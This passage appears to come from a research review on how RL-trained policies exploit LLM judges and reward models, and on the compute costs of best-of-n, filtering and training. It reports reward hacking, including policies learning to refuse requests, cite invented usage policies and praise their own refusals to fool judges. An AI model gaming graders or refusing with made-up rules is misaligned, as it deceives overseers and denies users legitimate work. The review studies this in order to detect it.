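| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

Every judge became a much worse filter for the policy it had trained. Larger Qwen judges degraded less than smaller ones, but model family also mattered, since the three largest judges are similar in size and their final filtering performance differed widely.

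The policies' accuracy on new problems hardly improved. A control run that directly rewarded correct answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the judges produced a detectable gain. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed entirely to the judges.

### Whether other scorers catch the same mistakes

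Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether judges from other model families would catch what the training judge missed. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 20%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%.

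Other judges then scored the same answers. Zhou's acceptance rates imply the following shares of wrong answers among those that each judge would let through:

| Filter | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 72% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75% | 79% |
| All three judges have to accept | 69% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem itself first | 4% | 4% |

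Using judges from other model families barely helped. They had taken no part in the training but still accepted more wrong answers after it. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted before. Training against all three judges at once did not help either. A larger judge that Zhou held out of this training accepted 56% of wrong answers before it and 85% after.

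Changing how the judge checked answers made a large difference. When it solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and accepted only a matching result, it let through about 1% of wrong answers. It did about as well when it could see the policy's answer but had to write down its own first. A judge that only reads a solution tends to assess whether it looks plausible, and judges from different families agree about plausibility more than they should.

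The experiment exaggerates the problem for most current systems. Zhou stopped the policy from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low, while the judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them itself. In a version with reasoning, the policy was right 84% of the time before training, and the acceptance rate ended only about 9 percentage points above accuracy. The remedy of having the judge solve the problem and compare answers also works only when the problem has a definite answer and the judge can find it, so it can't be used to check essays.

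Scorers share mistakes even when no model has been trained against them. On programming problems, three judges (two Qwen models and one Gemma model) all accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, 2.4 times as often as independent errors would predict. This agrees with the finding that ensembles don't remove errors that all their members share.

The programming test also shows the effect of filtering best-of-n outputs with the same scorer. Selecting the program the judge scored highest out of 16 raised the acceptance rate from about 47% to 88%, but raised the share of selected programs that passed the unit tests only from 27% to 29%. A filter using the same judge would therefore accept most of the selected programs, and at least two thirds of those it accepted would be wrong.

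### When a held-out judge notices the problem

A stronger judge can often detect that a policy is exploiting a weak one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini to check the rubric items, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers. For each stretch of training, the researchers calculated how many of the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three outside judges.

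With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on a separate medical test, where its score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

Even so, the outside judges missed some of the harm from training when they used the same rubric. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they didn't. A filter that uses the training rubric can therefore miss the same problems, even if a different model applies it.

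A held-out judge can also miss the exploitation completely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to train smaller judges, trained policies with those judges, and then graded the policies with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B detected when policies exploited judges that gave a score without reasoning first, but policies trained with reasoning judges learned a trick that fooled it too. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added a note praising the refusal.

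The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model using it scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing section, above Gemini 2.5 and behind only o3 among the models listed. Neither judge was fully independent of the training judges, which had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, because OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that some policies that exploit their reward score only slightly lower on a benchmark with a language-model judge.

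Regular checks with another judge are still worthwhile. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs one every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from another family, and records the share of rubric items that only the training judge accepts. A rising share is a good reason to stop training, though a flat share doesn't rule out problems.

No published test appears to cover the complete system in the hypothetical example, where a policy is trained by reinforcement learning and then deployed behind either the same scorer or an independent one. The experiments here support the claim that the training scorer becomes a poor filter, but they give much weaker support to the hope that another scorer will catch 90% of what remains. They mostly use small policies, mathematics problems and language-model judges, so the size of the effect for ordinary preference-trained reward models is unknown.

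### What each use costs

Training uses compute once, but best-of-n and filtering use it on every query, so which approach uses less in total depends on how many queries the model serves. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 5% as much processor time as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but more than 1.7 times as much for Beam in October 2026.

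Scoring can account for much of this computation. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges needed as many processors as the policies they trained. A full run used 64 processors for about 120 hours, or about 7,680 processor-hours.

Suppose that writing an answer takes 2 seconds of processor time and scoring it takes 0.2. These two figures are hypothetical, but they allow a rough comparison with the cost of that run:

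| Method | Extra processor time per query | Queries until it costs as much as the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes 90% of drafts | 0.44 seconds | 62 million |
| Filter that passes 50% of drafts | 2.4 seconds | 12 million |
| Best-of-16 | 33 seconds | 830,000 |

A filter that rarely rejects anything adds little compute, but best-of-16 soon uses more than training does. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs even less compute than training at the start. Drawing and scoring 30 answers to each of 10,000 prompts would take about 183 processor-hours at these rates, plus the time for SFT. However, developers have to repeat the training for each new version of the model, and the methods don't produce equally good answers.

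Checking everything a model writes can also take a lot of computation when the checker is itself a large model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computation as running the models.

### Choosing between the uses

Operators who can't change the policy's weights, for example because they use the model through another company's service, have to rely on best-of-n and filtering. Best-of-n works well if the policy often writes a good answer among several mediocre ones and the scorer ranks answers well. Filtering makes sense if a bad answer does more harm than no answer, there is an acceptable fallback, and the operator can use labelled answers to set the cutoff. Operators can use both, preferably with one scorer to pick the best draft and another to decide whether to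 release it.

Best-of-n also makes sense for a small number of valuable queries, even if the developer can change the weights. A company that needs 1,000 difficult reports a year has little reason to pay for a training run.

For a model with many users, rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a good first step because it is simple and developers can inspect the selected answers before training on them. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra compute and difficulty if the policy has to improve well beyond its current best answers and the reward stays reliable as the policy is optimized against it, as good unit tests do. With a learned reward model, a short run followed by fresh checks is safer than a long one.

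Even after training, a filter remains useful for enforcing rules that the model must almost never break. The results of Malik and colleagues suggest that the reward model for PPO should come from the policy's own lineage, which leaves scorers from other lineages available for the filter. A filter that checks answers in a different way, by running code or looking up a fact, is better still. To keep the filter independent, developers have to keep its scores out of training. If they later train the policy on the filter's decisions, they will need a new filter.
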